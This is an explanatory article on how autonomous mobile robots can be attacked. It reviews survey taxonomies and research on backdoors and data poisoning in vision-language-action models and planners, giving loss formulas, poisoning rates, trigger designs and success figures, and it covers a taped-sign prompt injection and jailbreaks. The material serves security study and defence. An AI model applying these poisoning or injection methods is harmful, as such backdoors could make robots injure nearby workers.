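# Where autonomous mobile robots can be attacked: training pipeline, system infrastructure and runtime perception

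## What are the parts of such a robot, and where can an attacker enter?

An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) plans its own route through a building using onboard sensors and a map. Older automated guided vehicles instead follow a wire, a strip of tape or some other fixed track. AMRs carry carts, bins and pallets in warehouses and factories, and some patrol buildings. MIT's *Autonomous Mobile Robots for Enhancing Warehouse Logistics* dates the idea to the 1940s and 1950s, when William Grey Walter built the robots Elmer and Elsie for research in neurophysiology. The first commercial AMR, the HelpMate, came in the 1990s and had sonar, infrared and vision systems.

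A modern AMR is also a networked computer, and much of what runs on it comes from firms other than its maker. Its supply chain is all the data, models, packages, parts and updates in the robot that others made. Its attack surface is every point where an adversary can first act on the system. The easiest way to find those points is to follow one robot through one job.

### From sensor to wheel

Suppose a warehouse AMR has to bring a cart from the loading dock to a packing station. It gets the order from a fleet server, the computer that assigns jobs and keeps the robots out of each other's way. Makers sell fleet software along with their robots. Omron, for example, offers fleet management with its new LD-150 and LD-300, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Omron launches new generation of LD Series autonomous mobile robots* (2026).

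The robot senses the aisle with a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with reflected laser light. Makers can fit 3D LiDAR, depth cameras or both, and *How to choose the right perception for mobile robots* (Chen, 2026) discusses this choice from a sensor maker's perspective. Localisation software matches the sensor data to a stored map to estimate the robot's position and heading. Many AMRs use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which builds the map and estimates the position from the same readings. A route planner then searches the map for a path to the packing station and revises it when a pallet or a person blocks the way. A motion controller converts the path into wheel speeds for the motors. *VLA Models*, a series by the consultancy Infosys, describes this pipeline as decades old, with each stage passing a structured output to the next.

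The system also has parts outside the pipeline. A safety-rated scanner, a certified laser sensor, stops the robot independently of its navigation software. The maker or the operator runs an update server that sends the robot new software over a network (an over-the-air, or OTA, update). The robot's programs exchange messages through middleware, commonly ROS 2, whose security features are optional.

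An attacker can do harm at any of the hand-offs, and the harm differs at each. If someone removes a pallet from the LiDAR data, the planner treats a blocked aisle as clear. A false position sends the robot along a correctly planned path from the wrong starting point. A false job from the fleet server can send several robots to the same corner even if each one drives correctly, and a false wheel command overrides the output of all the earlier stages.

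Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), model this general type of robot as a chain of functions. Perception turns the state of the surroundings into an observation, oₜ = P(sₜ). Planning uses the task u and the observations so far to produce a plan, pₜ = G(u, o₁…oₜ). A policy turns the observations and plan into an action, aₜ = Π(o₁…oₜ, pₜ). Control converts the action into motor commands that are physically possible from the robot's present state, cₜ = K(aₜ, xₜ), and execution moves the machine, xₜ₊₁ = E(xₜ, cₜ). The movement changes the scene in front of the sensors, so an error at time t also affects the planner's input at t + 1. The other two of the seven modules are middleware and external infrastructure (cloud services, communication links, suppliers). None of the seven represents an independent safety device such as the scanner,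 so an attack that passes through all of these equations has not yet got past the part of an AMR that exists to stop it.

### When one network replaces the chain

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is one neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) divide it into a visual encoder, which converts the image into lists of numbers; a language backbone, which combines those numbers with the instruction; and an action decoder, which produces the movement. They write the robot's policy as π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l), the probability the network assigns to each possible next action aₜ, given the observations so far, o₁…oₜ, and the instruction l. Some VLAs produce a chunk of future actions from a single observation, which makes the motion smoother but means the robot replans less often.

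In the modular design, an engineer can check the robot by reading the estimated position, the planned path and the speed command and comparing them. A VLA may expose none of these intermediate results. Its designers can still limit the speed it commands or place a safety-rated scanner beside it, but they can't directly read the reasons for a given movement from the network's internal numbers.

Those numbers are the weights, and they determine the model's behaviour. OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, has about seven billion of them. Few robot builders train such a model from scratch. They start from a checkpoint, which is a file of existing weights, and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own data. According to Li and colleagues, developers usually first train the encoder and the backbone on images and text from the internet, then fine-tune the backbone on recorded robot demonstrations,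 while the encoder typically stays frozen or changes only a little. One widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, pools roughly a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot, so a builder who uses it relies on every contributor having been careful.

Most VLAs learn from these recordings by imitation. Training adjusts the weights to lower −log π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l), summed over the demonstration, so that the model gives a higher probability to the actions the demonstrator took. This treats good and malicious demonstrations alike, which makes poisoning possible, where an attacker alters the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. For example, if someone adds recordings in which a yellow floor marker always goes together with driving straight on, whatever stands ahead, the model may acquire a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a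 chosen trigger is present. The trigger here is the marker, but it can also be a pattern, a word or a state of the robot itself, such as the position of its joints. Without the marker, the robot drives as it did before, so it will pass an acceptance test on ordinary routes.

An attacker who controls the training run does not need poisoned recordings. Gong and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from malicious fine-tuning, in which the adversary uses the training procedure to write a backdoor into the weights and then releases the checkpoint. They also note that both attacks typically require access to the model's internals and control over the training pipeline. These are much harder for an outsider to get than for a supplier or someone who has broken into a supplier's systems.

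### How many warehouse robots run on a VLA?

Few, if any, AMRs in routine commercial service seem to be steered by a VLA at the end of 2026. Amazon runs Proteus, an AMR that moves carts of close to 400 kilograms in dock areas, at 25 fulfilment centres in the United States. It has also presented a successor that takes instructions in plain language and works out priority, route and timing, but does not call it a VLA. Amazon is still piloting the successor in its own laboratories and plans to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. ABB's warehouse platform of July 2026 navigates by camera-based SLAM, according to Automation World's *ABB Robotics Launches Platform that Extends AI-Powered Visual Technology* (2026).

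VLAs are already in commercial use in a field related to AMRs. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, reports that Nomagic runs one on robots that pick and pack goods at Brack.Alltron, a Swiss online retailer. Nomagic uses the model for situations in which its robots get stuck and call for help, and says that it roughly halved the rate of such calls. The company also says that its VLAs do not reach 99.9% success on their own. Its older, conventional software surrounds the model, catches its errors and enforces safety. If AMR makers follow the same course, the VLA will be one component of a modular robot for some time, and an attacker who corrupts it will still have to get a bad output past the software around it.

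Work on navigation is moving in the same direction. On 3 December, NVIDIA (2026) published a developer guide to robot navigation with its Alpamayo reasoning models, which shows that tools are available but not that fleets use them. Infosys likewise treats VLA-driven AMRs that comply with ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, as a future development, probably through a certified safety layer that supervises the learned policy.

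Backdoors are also relevant to today's AMRs, because camera-based SLAM and object detection often use learned models, whose training data and checkpoints an attacker could corrupt. A corrupted detector can only misreport objects, though, and the planner can still check its output against a map and, in many robots, LiDAR readings. A corrupted VLA that steers the robot has much more control over its behavior, and most research on robot backdoors concerns such models.

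### Three ways to map the attack surface

*How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks*, by the security vendor VicOne, lists three layers where an attacker can compromise a robot: the training pipeline, the system infrastructure and runtime perception. VicOne's *Defending the Robotic Brain* covers them at greater length. An attacker can plant a backdoor in the training pipeline. System infrastructure includes firmware updates, middleware and wireless links. Runtime perception is what the robot takes in while it works.

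Attackers need different access for each layer. To plant a backdoor, they need influence over data, a training run or a checkpoint, perhaps months before anyone uses the robot. To attack the infrastructure, they need a route to the robot's network, its radio or a server it trusts. An attack through perception usually requires a person, or at least an object, inside the building.

VicOne treats the runtime layer differently in its two texts. In the text on model poisoning, the layers are successive steps of one attack. The poisoned model is delivered through the infrastructure layer, and a trigger in runtime perception then activates the backdoor already in the model's weights. *Defending the Robotic Brain* treats the layers as separate entrances, any one of which is enough for an attack. It describes attacks on runtime perception that require no firmware change or network breach, including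 printed patches that mislead a clean model and jailbreaks, which are instructions worded to get round a model's safety training. Both readings are reasonable, but the first holds only if an attacker can link the steps, while the second requires only that each attack works alone.

VicOne's example treats the layers as steps in a single attack. A hypothetical logistics operator has 50 AMRs that use a VLA for path planning and obstacle avoidance and receive monthly updates. An attacker compromises the infrastructure that signs the updates and inserts a model with a backdoor. During a night shift, a yellow floor marker triggers the backdoor, and for three metres a robot ignores the boundary of its obstacle detection while a forklift operator crosses. VicOne does not report testing this sequence on any machine. The scenario also assumes that collision avoidance relies on the VLA's own output,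 and it gives the VLA a role that, on the evidence above, it does not yet have in ordinary fleets. Some of the real flaws that VicOne cites for the infrastructure layer come from other kinds of robot. For example, the Bluetooth exploit chain UniPwn affected four-legged and humanoid machines.

Academic surveys from 2026 divide the system differently. Gong and colleagues use four nested layers. The foundation-model layer covers the model itself, including its parameters and checkpoints. The embodied-system layer is the robot's loop of perception, planning and execution. The supporting-ecosystem layer covers communication channels, cloud services, deployment infrastructure and suppliers, and the governance layer covers regulation, accountability and wider social harm. They applied the scheme to 96 papers, chosen from 290 candidates. The scheme includes governance because someone has to establish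 after an accident which firm's component failed, although governance is not a place where an attacker enters. Gong and colleagues find that the necessary records of updates and model versions are often incomplete or inaccessible.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer division, with twelve attack surfaces grouped into five layers. For robots that follow language, it has separate surfaces for the user's instruction, for stored memory and retrieved documents, and for signs and labels in the surroundings. VicOne's jailbreaks would fall under the user's instruction rather than perception, which seems the better place for them, since a person who tells a robot to do something dangerous has not deceived its sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead arranges its review by capability: perception, cognition,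 planning, action and interaction, and finally "agentic" systems with memory and tools. This order is convenient for covering more than 500 papers, but an attacker's point of entry has to be worked out separately.

### The rule of the first broken boundary

Almost any attack could go under several headings. A backdoor, for example, begins in training, takes effect through a camera and finally affects how the wheels move. Liu and colleagues therefore define the attack surface as the first boundary where an attacker can directly tamper with a representation inside the system, such as an image, a map or a plan, and make it untrustworthy. They write an attack as ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩, where B₀ is the first compromised trust boundary, M the mechanism, P the path along which the effect spreads and E the final effect. They classify attacks by B₀ alone, because one mechanism can enter at several places,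 and classifying by physical result would count every attack that ends in a collision as an attack on the motors.

When a yellow floor marker sets off a poisoned model, the attack belongs to the surface that Liu and colleagues call model, data and supply chain, because the attacker first acted on the training data or the weights. The camera works correctly and the marker really is there. They call the marker a "trigger carrier" and distinguish it from the surface where the attacker implanted the behaviour. The backdoor therefore remains in the robot even if the operator repaints the floor or buys a camera that resists interference.

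Gong and colleagues similarly assign each study to the layer where the risk mainly enters. They place BadVLA, which plants a backdoor in a VLA's weights, in the foundation-model layer. But they place TrojanRobot, which puts a poisoned vision-language module into a modular robot, in the supporting ecosystem, because the module comes from an outside supplier. Liu and colleagues place both attacks in the supply chain. The disagreement is small, but a count of "model attacks" would include different studies in each survey.

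A forged update is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues ask twelve questions in order, and the first "yes" determines the attack surface. The first question is whether the attacker introduced malicious influence during training, fine-tuning, or the distribution of models and components. An update that carries a tampered model appears to meet this test, which would place the attack in the supply chain. But if the attacker began by stealing a credential or breaking into the update service, the earliest boundary to fail was in the network and its services, which come tenth on the list. The survey's definition, which goes by the earliest boundary to fail, then gives a different surface from the questions. The survey also gives both labels to a related case, a tampered software package that steals the security keys of ROS 2 robots. Gong and colleagues place the same package in the supporting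 ecosystem, and VicOne would place a forged update under system infrastructure. These coarser classifications are easier to use for this case, but they give less information about what failed first.

An attacker can also enter through text that the robot reads. Suppose someone tapes up a sheet of paper with an instruction to turn left, and the robot's model reads the words correctly and obeys. The sensors worked, but the robot failed to separate information about its surroundings from commands given by an authorised user. Liu and colleagues assign this case to the physical semantic environment, meaning signs, labels and screens that the robot reads as they are. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a model err without any change to the model, belongs to perception and sensors because the image itself misleads the model. More robust perception helps against the patch, but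 it would make the robot better at reading the sign, so the builder must instead restrict what text in the scene can make the robot do. A modular AMR that steers by LiDAR and has no component for reading text is immune to the sign because it detects only a flat surface.

The first-boundary rule also clarifies VicOne's 50-robot scenario, which touches every layer of the three-layer map. Under the rule, the attack has one entrance, at the signing and distribution of the update, and everything afterwards is propagation. If the operator could block that entrance, the floor marker would have no special effect on the robots. The rule's drawback is that it directs attention to the start of the chain, while a later barrier may be cheaper to build or may stop several attacks at once. Liu and colleagues keep the propagation path in their notation for this reason. Gong and colleagues warn about the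 reverse mistake of relying only on a later barrier, since a monitor that blocks an unsafe motion leaves the poisoned checkpoint in place for the next task.

### What the survey counts, and what it cannot count

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026 and labelled each with the surfaces it covers.

| Attack surface | What the attacker alters | Attack records | Defence records |
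|---|---|---|---|
| Model, data and supply chain | Training data, checkpoints, outside components | 16 | 12 |
| User instruction | The task given by an authorised user | 15 | 8 |
| Context and memory | History, retrieved documents, tool results | 2 | 2 |
| Physical semantic environment | Signs, labels and screens | 10 | 5 |
| Perception and sensors | Images, LiDAR signals, sound | 29 | 20 |
| World state and localisation | Position, occupancy, joint state | 4 | 8 |
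| Internal reasoning | Hidden representations, attention | 12 | 10 |
| Task planning | Goals, paths, order of steps | 17 | 22 |
| Action interface | Code, commands, action outputs | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware, network and services | Messages, credentials, remote services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | Claims and shared memory | 4 | 4 |
| Execution and availability | Trajectories, motor commands, stopping | 5 | 18 |

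Half of the attack records concern perception, and about a quarter concern the model supply chain. Middleware and networks appear in a tenth of the attack records but in only two of the 61 defence records, the lowest ratio of defences to attacks on any surface. Defence research concentrates on the action interface, where a checker can reject a dangerous command whatever its cause. Liu and colleagues consider this focus understandable but insufficient, because a monitor there may judge a single action correctly and still miss the false map or message that led to it.

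A record can carry several labels, so the columns add up to far more than 58 and 61. Six of the sixteen supply-chain attacks, mostly backdoors with visual triggers, also appear under perception. The figure of 29 therefore includes attacks that involve perception at any stage, even if they entered during training. Finding out how often each entry point comes first would require going back to the individual papers.

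The numbers also don't measure danger. Liu and colleagues note that their counts reflect academic attention, and that work on perception and actions is abundant partly because VLAs are popular and benchmarks for them are easy to build. Studying a fleet server requires access to one, but a researcher can test an image perturbation thousands of times in simulation without owning a robot. Much of the corpus relies primarily on simulation.

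The figure for middleware is also low because Liu and colleagues set out to survey robots built on foundation models and deliberately left out most conventional research on robot security. Only five of the 58 attack records come from the category for system-level work that does not centre on such a model. Flaws in ROS 2, wireless links or update software usually come to light through vulnerability records and security advisories, and a maker can have dozens of these without adding one paper to the table. A count of papers also doesn't show how many AMRs have the weak component, what access an attacker must first obtain, or how often another safeguard stops the robot in time, all of which are needed to estimate risk.

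## How is a backdoor put into a robot's model during training?

An attacker who plants a backdoor needs the same set of weights to produce normal behaviour without the trigger and altered behaviour with it. Training adjusts the weights to lower a single number, the loss, so the attacker has to make the loss depend on both behaviours.

### Two aims in one loss

Let x be the robot's input, meaning the camera images and the instruction together, and a the action that a demonstrator took. Let x′ be an input that contains the trigger, and a′ the action the attacker wants there. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, write the loss as

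L(θ) = −E_clean[log π(a | x)] − E_poisoned[log π(a′ | x′)]

θ denotes the weights of the policy π, and E denotes an average over the clean or poisoned demonstrations. The first term is the usual imitation loss on ordinary scenes. The second is the same loss on scenes that contain the trigger, with the attacker's actions in place of the correct ones.

Bad demonstrations in the dataset are enough to lower the second term, without any change to the training program. In practice, training pools all the demonstrations, so the second term is weighted by the bad ones' share of the data, which is about 4% if one demonstration in 25 is bad.

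A network can usually satisfy both terms because the trigger distinguishes the two cases. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between the trigger and the attacker's action as a shortcut. The trigger predicts that action so reliably that the model learns to rely on it, while still responding normally to clean inputs.

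In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the robot to fail, so no a′ is needed. The attacker can replace the second term with +λ·E[log π(a | x′)], which falls as the correct action becomes less likely in triggered scenes; λ weights this term against the first. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses what the robot does instead.

### Running the training, or only supplying data

An attacker who runs the training can change the loss, the order of the steps and which weights to update. This could be a company that trains models for customers ("training as a service") or anyone who fine-tunes an open VLA and publishes the checkpoint. The attacker can also design the backdoor to survive the buyer's own fine-tuning, as in INFUSE.

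An attacker who only contributes demonstrations can't change the loss function and may not know which model the victim will train, so the poisoned demonstrations alone must create the backdoor. Several of the attacks below succeed under these restrictions, which weakens Gong and colleagues' statement that data poisoning typically requires access to the model's internals and control over the training pipeline.

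### How BadVLA separates triggered scenes from clean ones

*BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker fully controls the training run. It divides the vision-language-action (VLA) model into a perception module, a language backbone and an action module, and trains the model in two stages.

In the first stage they change only how the model represents what it sees. Let h(x) be the features, the list of numbers that the model under attack computes from input x, and h₀(x) the features from an untouched copy. The loss for this stage is

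L₁ = mean‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² − α · mean‖h(x′) − h(x)‖²

The first part keeps the features of clean scenes where they were. The second part pushes the features of triggered scenes away from those of clean scenes, and α sets how strongly. The cosine similarity between a scene's features with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 before this stage to 0.21 after it. A similarity of 1 means that the features point in the same direction.

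In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the backbone and the action module on clean demonstrations only, so they are never trained on features from the triggered region. When the trigger appears after deployment, they receive features unlike any in their training, and their output becomes erratic. The arm typically starts normally and then drifts off course as small errors add up.

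The training data for this attack contain no malicious movement, so a reviewer who watched every demonstration would find nothing wrong. The tradeoff is that the attacker doesn't choose what the robot will do.

Zhou, Tie and colleagues tested the method mainly on OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (also known as LIBERO-10). The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Every part of the method was necessary. Without the term that separates the features, the average attack score fell to 1.2%. Without the term that anchors the clean features, average clean success fell from 96.7% to 74.2%. Without the second stage, the model could not do any of the tasks.

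They also tried plain data poisoning, pairing the trigger with random movements, and the resulting model failed every task even without the trigger. They took this as a sign that simple poisoning doesn't work on VLAs, but later results contradict that. The random movements are the more likely cause of the failure, because a model can learn coherent wrong actions from examples much more easily than random ones.

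### A score that counts every failure

An attack success rate (ASR) should reflect both of the attacker's aims, and *BadVLA* uses a formula that combines them:

ASR = min(1, (1 − S_t / B_t) · (S_c / B_c)) × 100%

S_t and S_c are the backdoored model's task success rates with the trigger and without it. B_t and B_c are the same two rates for an untampered baseline model. The first factor measures how much of the baseline's success the trigger removes, and the second measures how much clean performance the backdoored model has kept.

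In the LIBERO-10 test of the pixel-block trigger, the baseline model succeeds in 96.7% of runs with or without the block. The backdoored model succeeds in 95.0% of runs without the block and in none with it. The attack's score is (1 − 0/96.7) × (95.0/96.7) = 0.982, or 98.2%. It falls short of 100% only because the backdoored model does slightly worse than the baseline on clean runs. Elsewhere in the paper, the same results of 95.0% and 0% score 100% because the baseline there is 95.0%, so differences of a point or two between attacks mean little.

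The larger problem is that the formula counts any task failure as a success for the attacker, so an arm that freezes gets the same score as one that hits a person. For untargeted attacks, *AttackVLA* uses a cruder measure, one minus the success rate, which also counts failures the attack didn't cause. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an untampered OpenVLA failed 32.3% of its LIBERO tasks with the trigger object on the table, and 56.0% of those in the Long suite. BadVLA's formula avoids this by dividing by the baseline.

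*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while the robot runs, shows that a single score can hide differences in how attacks change a robot's behavior. It compares three attacks on one LIBERO-10 task, in which the robot should put a can of soup and some tomato sauce in a basket. With BadVLA's trigger present, the arm moves away from the objects. Under the GoBA attack, it picks up a different object and carries it off. Under the DropVLA attack, it approaches the right object, but its gripper opens at the wrong moment.

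The difference is just as important for an AMR. A robot that stops in an aisle for no reason has failed its task and causes a delay. VicOne's scenario with the yellow floor marker requires the robot to keep driving smoothly for three metres while ignoring an obstacle. That is a targeted attack, and a 98.2% score for causing failures is weak evidence that anyone could carry it out.

### Making the robot do something in particular

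*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents GoBA, an attack in which the attacker can only add demonstrations to a dataset. The trigger is an object in the simulated scene, a box with a toxic-material warning on it. Human operators recorded the poisoned demonstrations in LIBERO. In them, the instruction stays the same, but the arm picks up the box and puts it down on the right-hand side of the table. The poisoned demonstrations made up 10% of the training set.

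Zhou, Xiao and colleagues sort the triggered runs into three levels: the arm touches nothing, it reaches for the box but doesn't finish the task, or it completes the attacker's task. Their abstract reports a 97.0% success rate for full completion, which is the average for one model, π0. The average for OpenVLA is 58.4%, and in most of the remaining OpenVLA runs the arm reached for the box but failed to grasp it or place it correctly. The same OpenVLA attack scores 99.6% by BadVLA's formula. Clean success fell by no more than 0.3 points on any suite for either model.

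They also varied the trigger, using OpenVLA as the model and a packet of cookies instead of the box. A plain white wrapper raised full completion from 62.3% to 77.3%. A knife, which is hard for the arm to grasp, lowered it to 25.6%. On the project page, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues add that the attack is less reliable with more trigger objects in the scene, and that a third one close to the original reduced its success by up to 35.1%.

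Their most surprising claim is that the size of the trigger hardly matters. A packet about a tenth as long, with a thousandth of the volume, still gave 52.0%. However, they ran this test with a different bad movement, in which the arm picks up the correct object but puts it in the wrong place, so that ease of grasping would not affect the comparison. With the full-size packet, this attack reached only 49.3% and they class it as unsuccessful, so the claim needs testing on a stronger attack.

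BackdoorVLA, which Li, Zhao and colleagues introduce in *AttackVLA*, also replaces whole movements. The attack poisons 4% of the demonstrations and uses two triggers together, an object in the scene and a phrase in the instruction. It succeeds if the robot then carries out a long sequence of actions from a different task. The reported success rate in LIBERO averages 58.4% over three models: 75.4% for OpenVLA, 51.6% for SpatialVLA and 48.2% for π0-fast. GoBA's figure for OpenVLA is also 58.4%, but it measures something else.

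The results behind those averages vary widely between suites. On OpenVLA, BackdoorVLA completed the attacker's sequence in every run of the Object suite but in only 19.2% of runs in the Long suite. On π0-fast, it did so in 10.0% of runs in the Goal suite and 82.2% in the Spatial suite. Taking over a robot is evidently much harder than disrupting it, since BadVLA made all three models fail in more than 98% of runs on average in the same benchmark.

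### How few bad demonstrations are enough?

A small share of poisoned data is easier to slip into training and harder to find. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues tested GoBA and BackdoorVLA with only 1% of demonstrations poisoned, using the same target movements for both. GoBA's average success rate on π0 was 13.3%, compared with 97.0% in its own paper, where 10% of demonstrations were poisoned, but the trigger and target also differed between the two tests. The arms nearly always approached the trigger object but failed later, while carrying it, releasing it or setting it down.

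Huang and colleagues explain this by the pooled loss. With 99 clean demonstrations for every bad one, most weight updates serve the clean tasks, and many of them push against what the model is learning from the bad examples. Their remedy has two parts:

- Before training the model, they optimise the trigger object itself. They adjust its texture, size and position until the unmodified VLA already pays attention to it and leans towards the desired movement.
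- During training, they use two separate LoRA adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Clean demonstrations update one adapter and bad demonstrations the other, with a correction that stops the second from harming clean performance. At the end they merge both into the model, so no separate part remains for anyone to find.

With 1% poisoned data, OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered runs in LIBERO's Spatial suite. It completed its proper task in 95.2% of clean runs there. Across four models and all four suites, the attack's success rate averaged 78.2%, compared with 15.5% for the better of the two older methods.

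The attacker here controls the training as well as the small percentage of poisoned data, and so needs more access than someone who can only contribute a few files. The paper's comparisons roughly show how much that control adds. The attack's success rate was 20.4% with an ordinary trigger and the full training method, and 68.8% with the optimised trigger and a single shared adapter. Most of the gain therefore comes from the trigger, which an outsider could in principle design on a public copy of the model. Huang and colleagues did not study such an outsider.

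*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs even less data, and its attacker has no access to the training process. It targets a single action, opening the gripper, whereas GoBA targets a whole task. The attacker draws a red circle into the camera images of a few recordings and changes the recorded gripper command from closed to open. The change has to cover a block of consecutive steps because VLAs of this type learn from short overlapping windows, and an isolated change would give the same moment conflicting labels in different windows.

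In LIBERO, poisoning 0.31% of the 432 training recordings, or one or two of them, made OpenVLA open its gripper within 0.05 seconds of simulated time in 98.67% to 99.83% of triggered runs. Without the trigger, the poisoned model kept more than 98% of the untampered model's performance. Text-only triggers were unreliable at such low poisoning rates.

DropVLA and the 1% attack suggest that the amount of data an attacker needs depends on how much the robot has to do after the trigger appears. A gripper command is one number with two settings, while picking up an object and setting it on a plate takes many steps that must all go right. The simple case is the more worrying one for a mobile robot, because a dangerous act can be as short as failing to brake. Xu and colleagues list braking among the actions such an attack could target, but they tested only the gripper.

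### Triggers that don't look like triggers

A red circle or a box with a warning label may attract attention, so some attackers choose triggers that people are unlikely to notice.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, use the robot's own state, namely the joint angles of an arm at the start of a task. The attacker can alter training data but knows nothing about the victim's model. To find a suitable pose, Guo and colleagues search over small shifts t from the normal starting pose and look for the lowest value of

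O(t) = λ₁f₁(t) + λ₂f₂(t) + λ₃p(t)

Here f₁ is a small stand-in model's error in learning the bad actions from the shifted pose, f₂ is its error on normal behaviour, and p is a penalty for shifts large enough to notice. The attack uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates, mixes them and adds random changes.

Guo and colleagues report an ASR above 90% for five models on five real tasks with an SO101, a small robot arm. An attack counts as successful if the task fails. The approach avoids problems with lighting and viewing angle, and the trigger isn't obvious in a camera image. But someone has to put the arm into the trigger pose, and they imagine a maintenance technician doing so during calibration. A technician could harm the robot in simpler ways, though these might be easier to trace. Guo and colleagues say the method would also work on other robots with an adjustable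 starting state. For an AMR, this might be its position and heading at the charging dock.

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model with an altered loss and then publishes it as an improved version. The triggers are ordinary sights in a room, such as an upside-down cup, an open drawer, a potted plant or a person in a plaid shirt. The attack targets models like π0, which produce movements by flow matching. Such a model starts from random noise ε and moves it in small steps towards an action A. During training it receives mixtures τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action), and learns the direction A − ε from the noise to the action.

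When the trigger is present, FlowHijack trains the model to head for a malicious action A* instead, but only early in the process, up to τ = 0.4. The small error in direction then carries through to the finished movement. A* can be a fixed pose, which paralyses the arm, or the correct action with a constant offset, which makes the arm miss. An extra loss term keeps the length of the direction vector close to normal, so the robot moves at an ordinary speed and a monitor that looks for jerky or fast motion is less likely to detect the attack. An and colleagues report high attack success with little loss of clean performance, in LIBERO and on a real Franka arm.

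FlowHijack also argues that backdoors designed for models like OpenVLA, which generate actions as a series of symbols, can't be transferred directly to flow-matching models. But in GoBA's results, plain data poisoning worked better on π0, a flow-matching model, than on OpenVLA, which is evidence against applying this claim to all backdoors. FlowHijack mainly adds ways to disguise the trigger and the resulting movement.

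### Poisoning data that nobody has recorded yet

Robot demonstrations are expensive, so some developers now generate more of them with a world model, a network that predicts what a camera would see next. One type of world model takes a starting image and a written description of the task and produces a video of the robot doing it. Another model then infers the robot's movements from the video, and the result becomes training data.

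*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that sells recordings of human-operated robots. The company changes the video frames too slightly for a person to notice, and every recording it sells shows safe behaviour. The changes take effect only when the buyer feeds the frames to a world model, which then generates a dangerous demonstration instead of the one the buyer described. Checking the purchased data won't reveal the dangerous demonstrations, because they don't exist until the buyer generates them. The seller needs a copy of the world model to compute the changes, which is plausible if the model has been published.

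Rathbun and colleagues tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a public world model, using nine dangerous objects in simulated kitchen and gift-wrapping scenes. When the camera angle was slightly unfamiliar and the description vague, the model generated the dangerous act in 5% to 100% of attempts, depending on the object, averaging about 42%. When the angle was familiar and the description precise, the average was about 4%, and the model never or almost never generated the act for seven of the nine objects. The attacker can exploit the first condition because the seller chooses the scenes and the camera position.

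Rathbun and colleagues did not train a VLA on the generated videos, so they did not test the full attack. The videos showed impossible grasps and objects that appeared from nowhere, and the software for recovering the movements was too inaccurate. The researchers call this part a proof of concept.

They completed the whole chain only in a much simpler simulated task called Single Wall, where an agent learns by trial and error with the world model as its training environment. They altered 5% of the starting images so that the world model's predictions broke down unless the agent chose one particular action. The trained agent solved its task normally, but ran into the bottom right corner when the trigger was in view.

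### Backdoors in the planner

A robot can also use a language model only for planning and leave movement to conventional software. Judging by Amazon's planned successor to Proteus, AMR makers are adopting something closer to this arrangement than to a VLA.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) attacks such a planner. The language model is on a central server that the attacker can't reach. Each robot has a soft prompt, a short list of trained numbers that is sent to the model with the user's request and adapts the model to the robot's job. The attacker either supplies the data for training the soft prompt or has access to the training. With the resulting soft prompt, the model produces normal plans for normal requests and a harmful plan if the request contains one of several made-up words.

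The ASR was between 97.3% and 100% across seven language models. An attack counted as successful if the written plan contained all the harmful steps, even if no robot carried them out. Al Nahian and colleagues also ran the plans for requests without a trigger word in VirtualHome, a household simulator. The backdoored models' plans reached their goals in 44.5% to 70.7% of runs, slightly more often than those of cleanly trained models. Even the clean models often failed, which would make an occasional odd plan less suspicious.

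The choice of trigger words affects how well the backdoor stays hidden. When Al Nahian and colleagues used ten words like those in earlier work, the planner learned to treat almost any strange word as a trigger, and random words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. With words from an optimised distribution, the figure was 2.5%.

They then asked a real robot to serve an apple and included the trigger word in the request. The robot placed the apple on a cutting board, took a toy knife and moved to cut a toy hand. DeGeurin (2026) reported the demonstration for a general audience in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. The attacker also has to get the word into the request, which on a fleet of AMRs would require access to the fleet software or a worker's terminal. *BEAT*, a related attack on planners that work from camera images, removes this requirement by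 using objects in the surroundings as triggers.

### How much of this happened on a real robot?

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Simulated test | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Training run | Arm (LIBERO, SimplerEnv) | None |
| GoBA | Added demonstrations | Arm (LIBERO) | None |
| BackdoorVLA | Altered demonstrations | Arm (LIBERO) | Franka arm |
| DropVLA | Altered demonstrations | Arm (LIBERO) | Franka arm |
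| Huang and colleagues' 1% attack | Training run | Arm (LIBERO) | AgileX PiPER arm |
| State Backdoor | Demonstrations, later the starting pose | Arm | SO101 arm |
| FlowHijack | Training run | Arm (LIBERO) | Franka arm |
| World-model poisoning | Video frames in sold data | Generated video, Single Wall | None |
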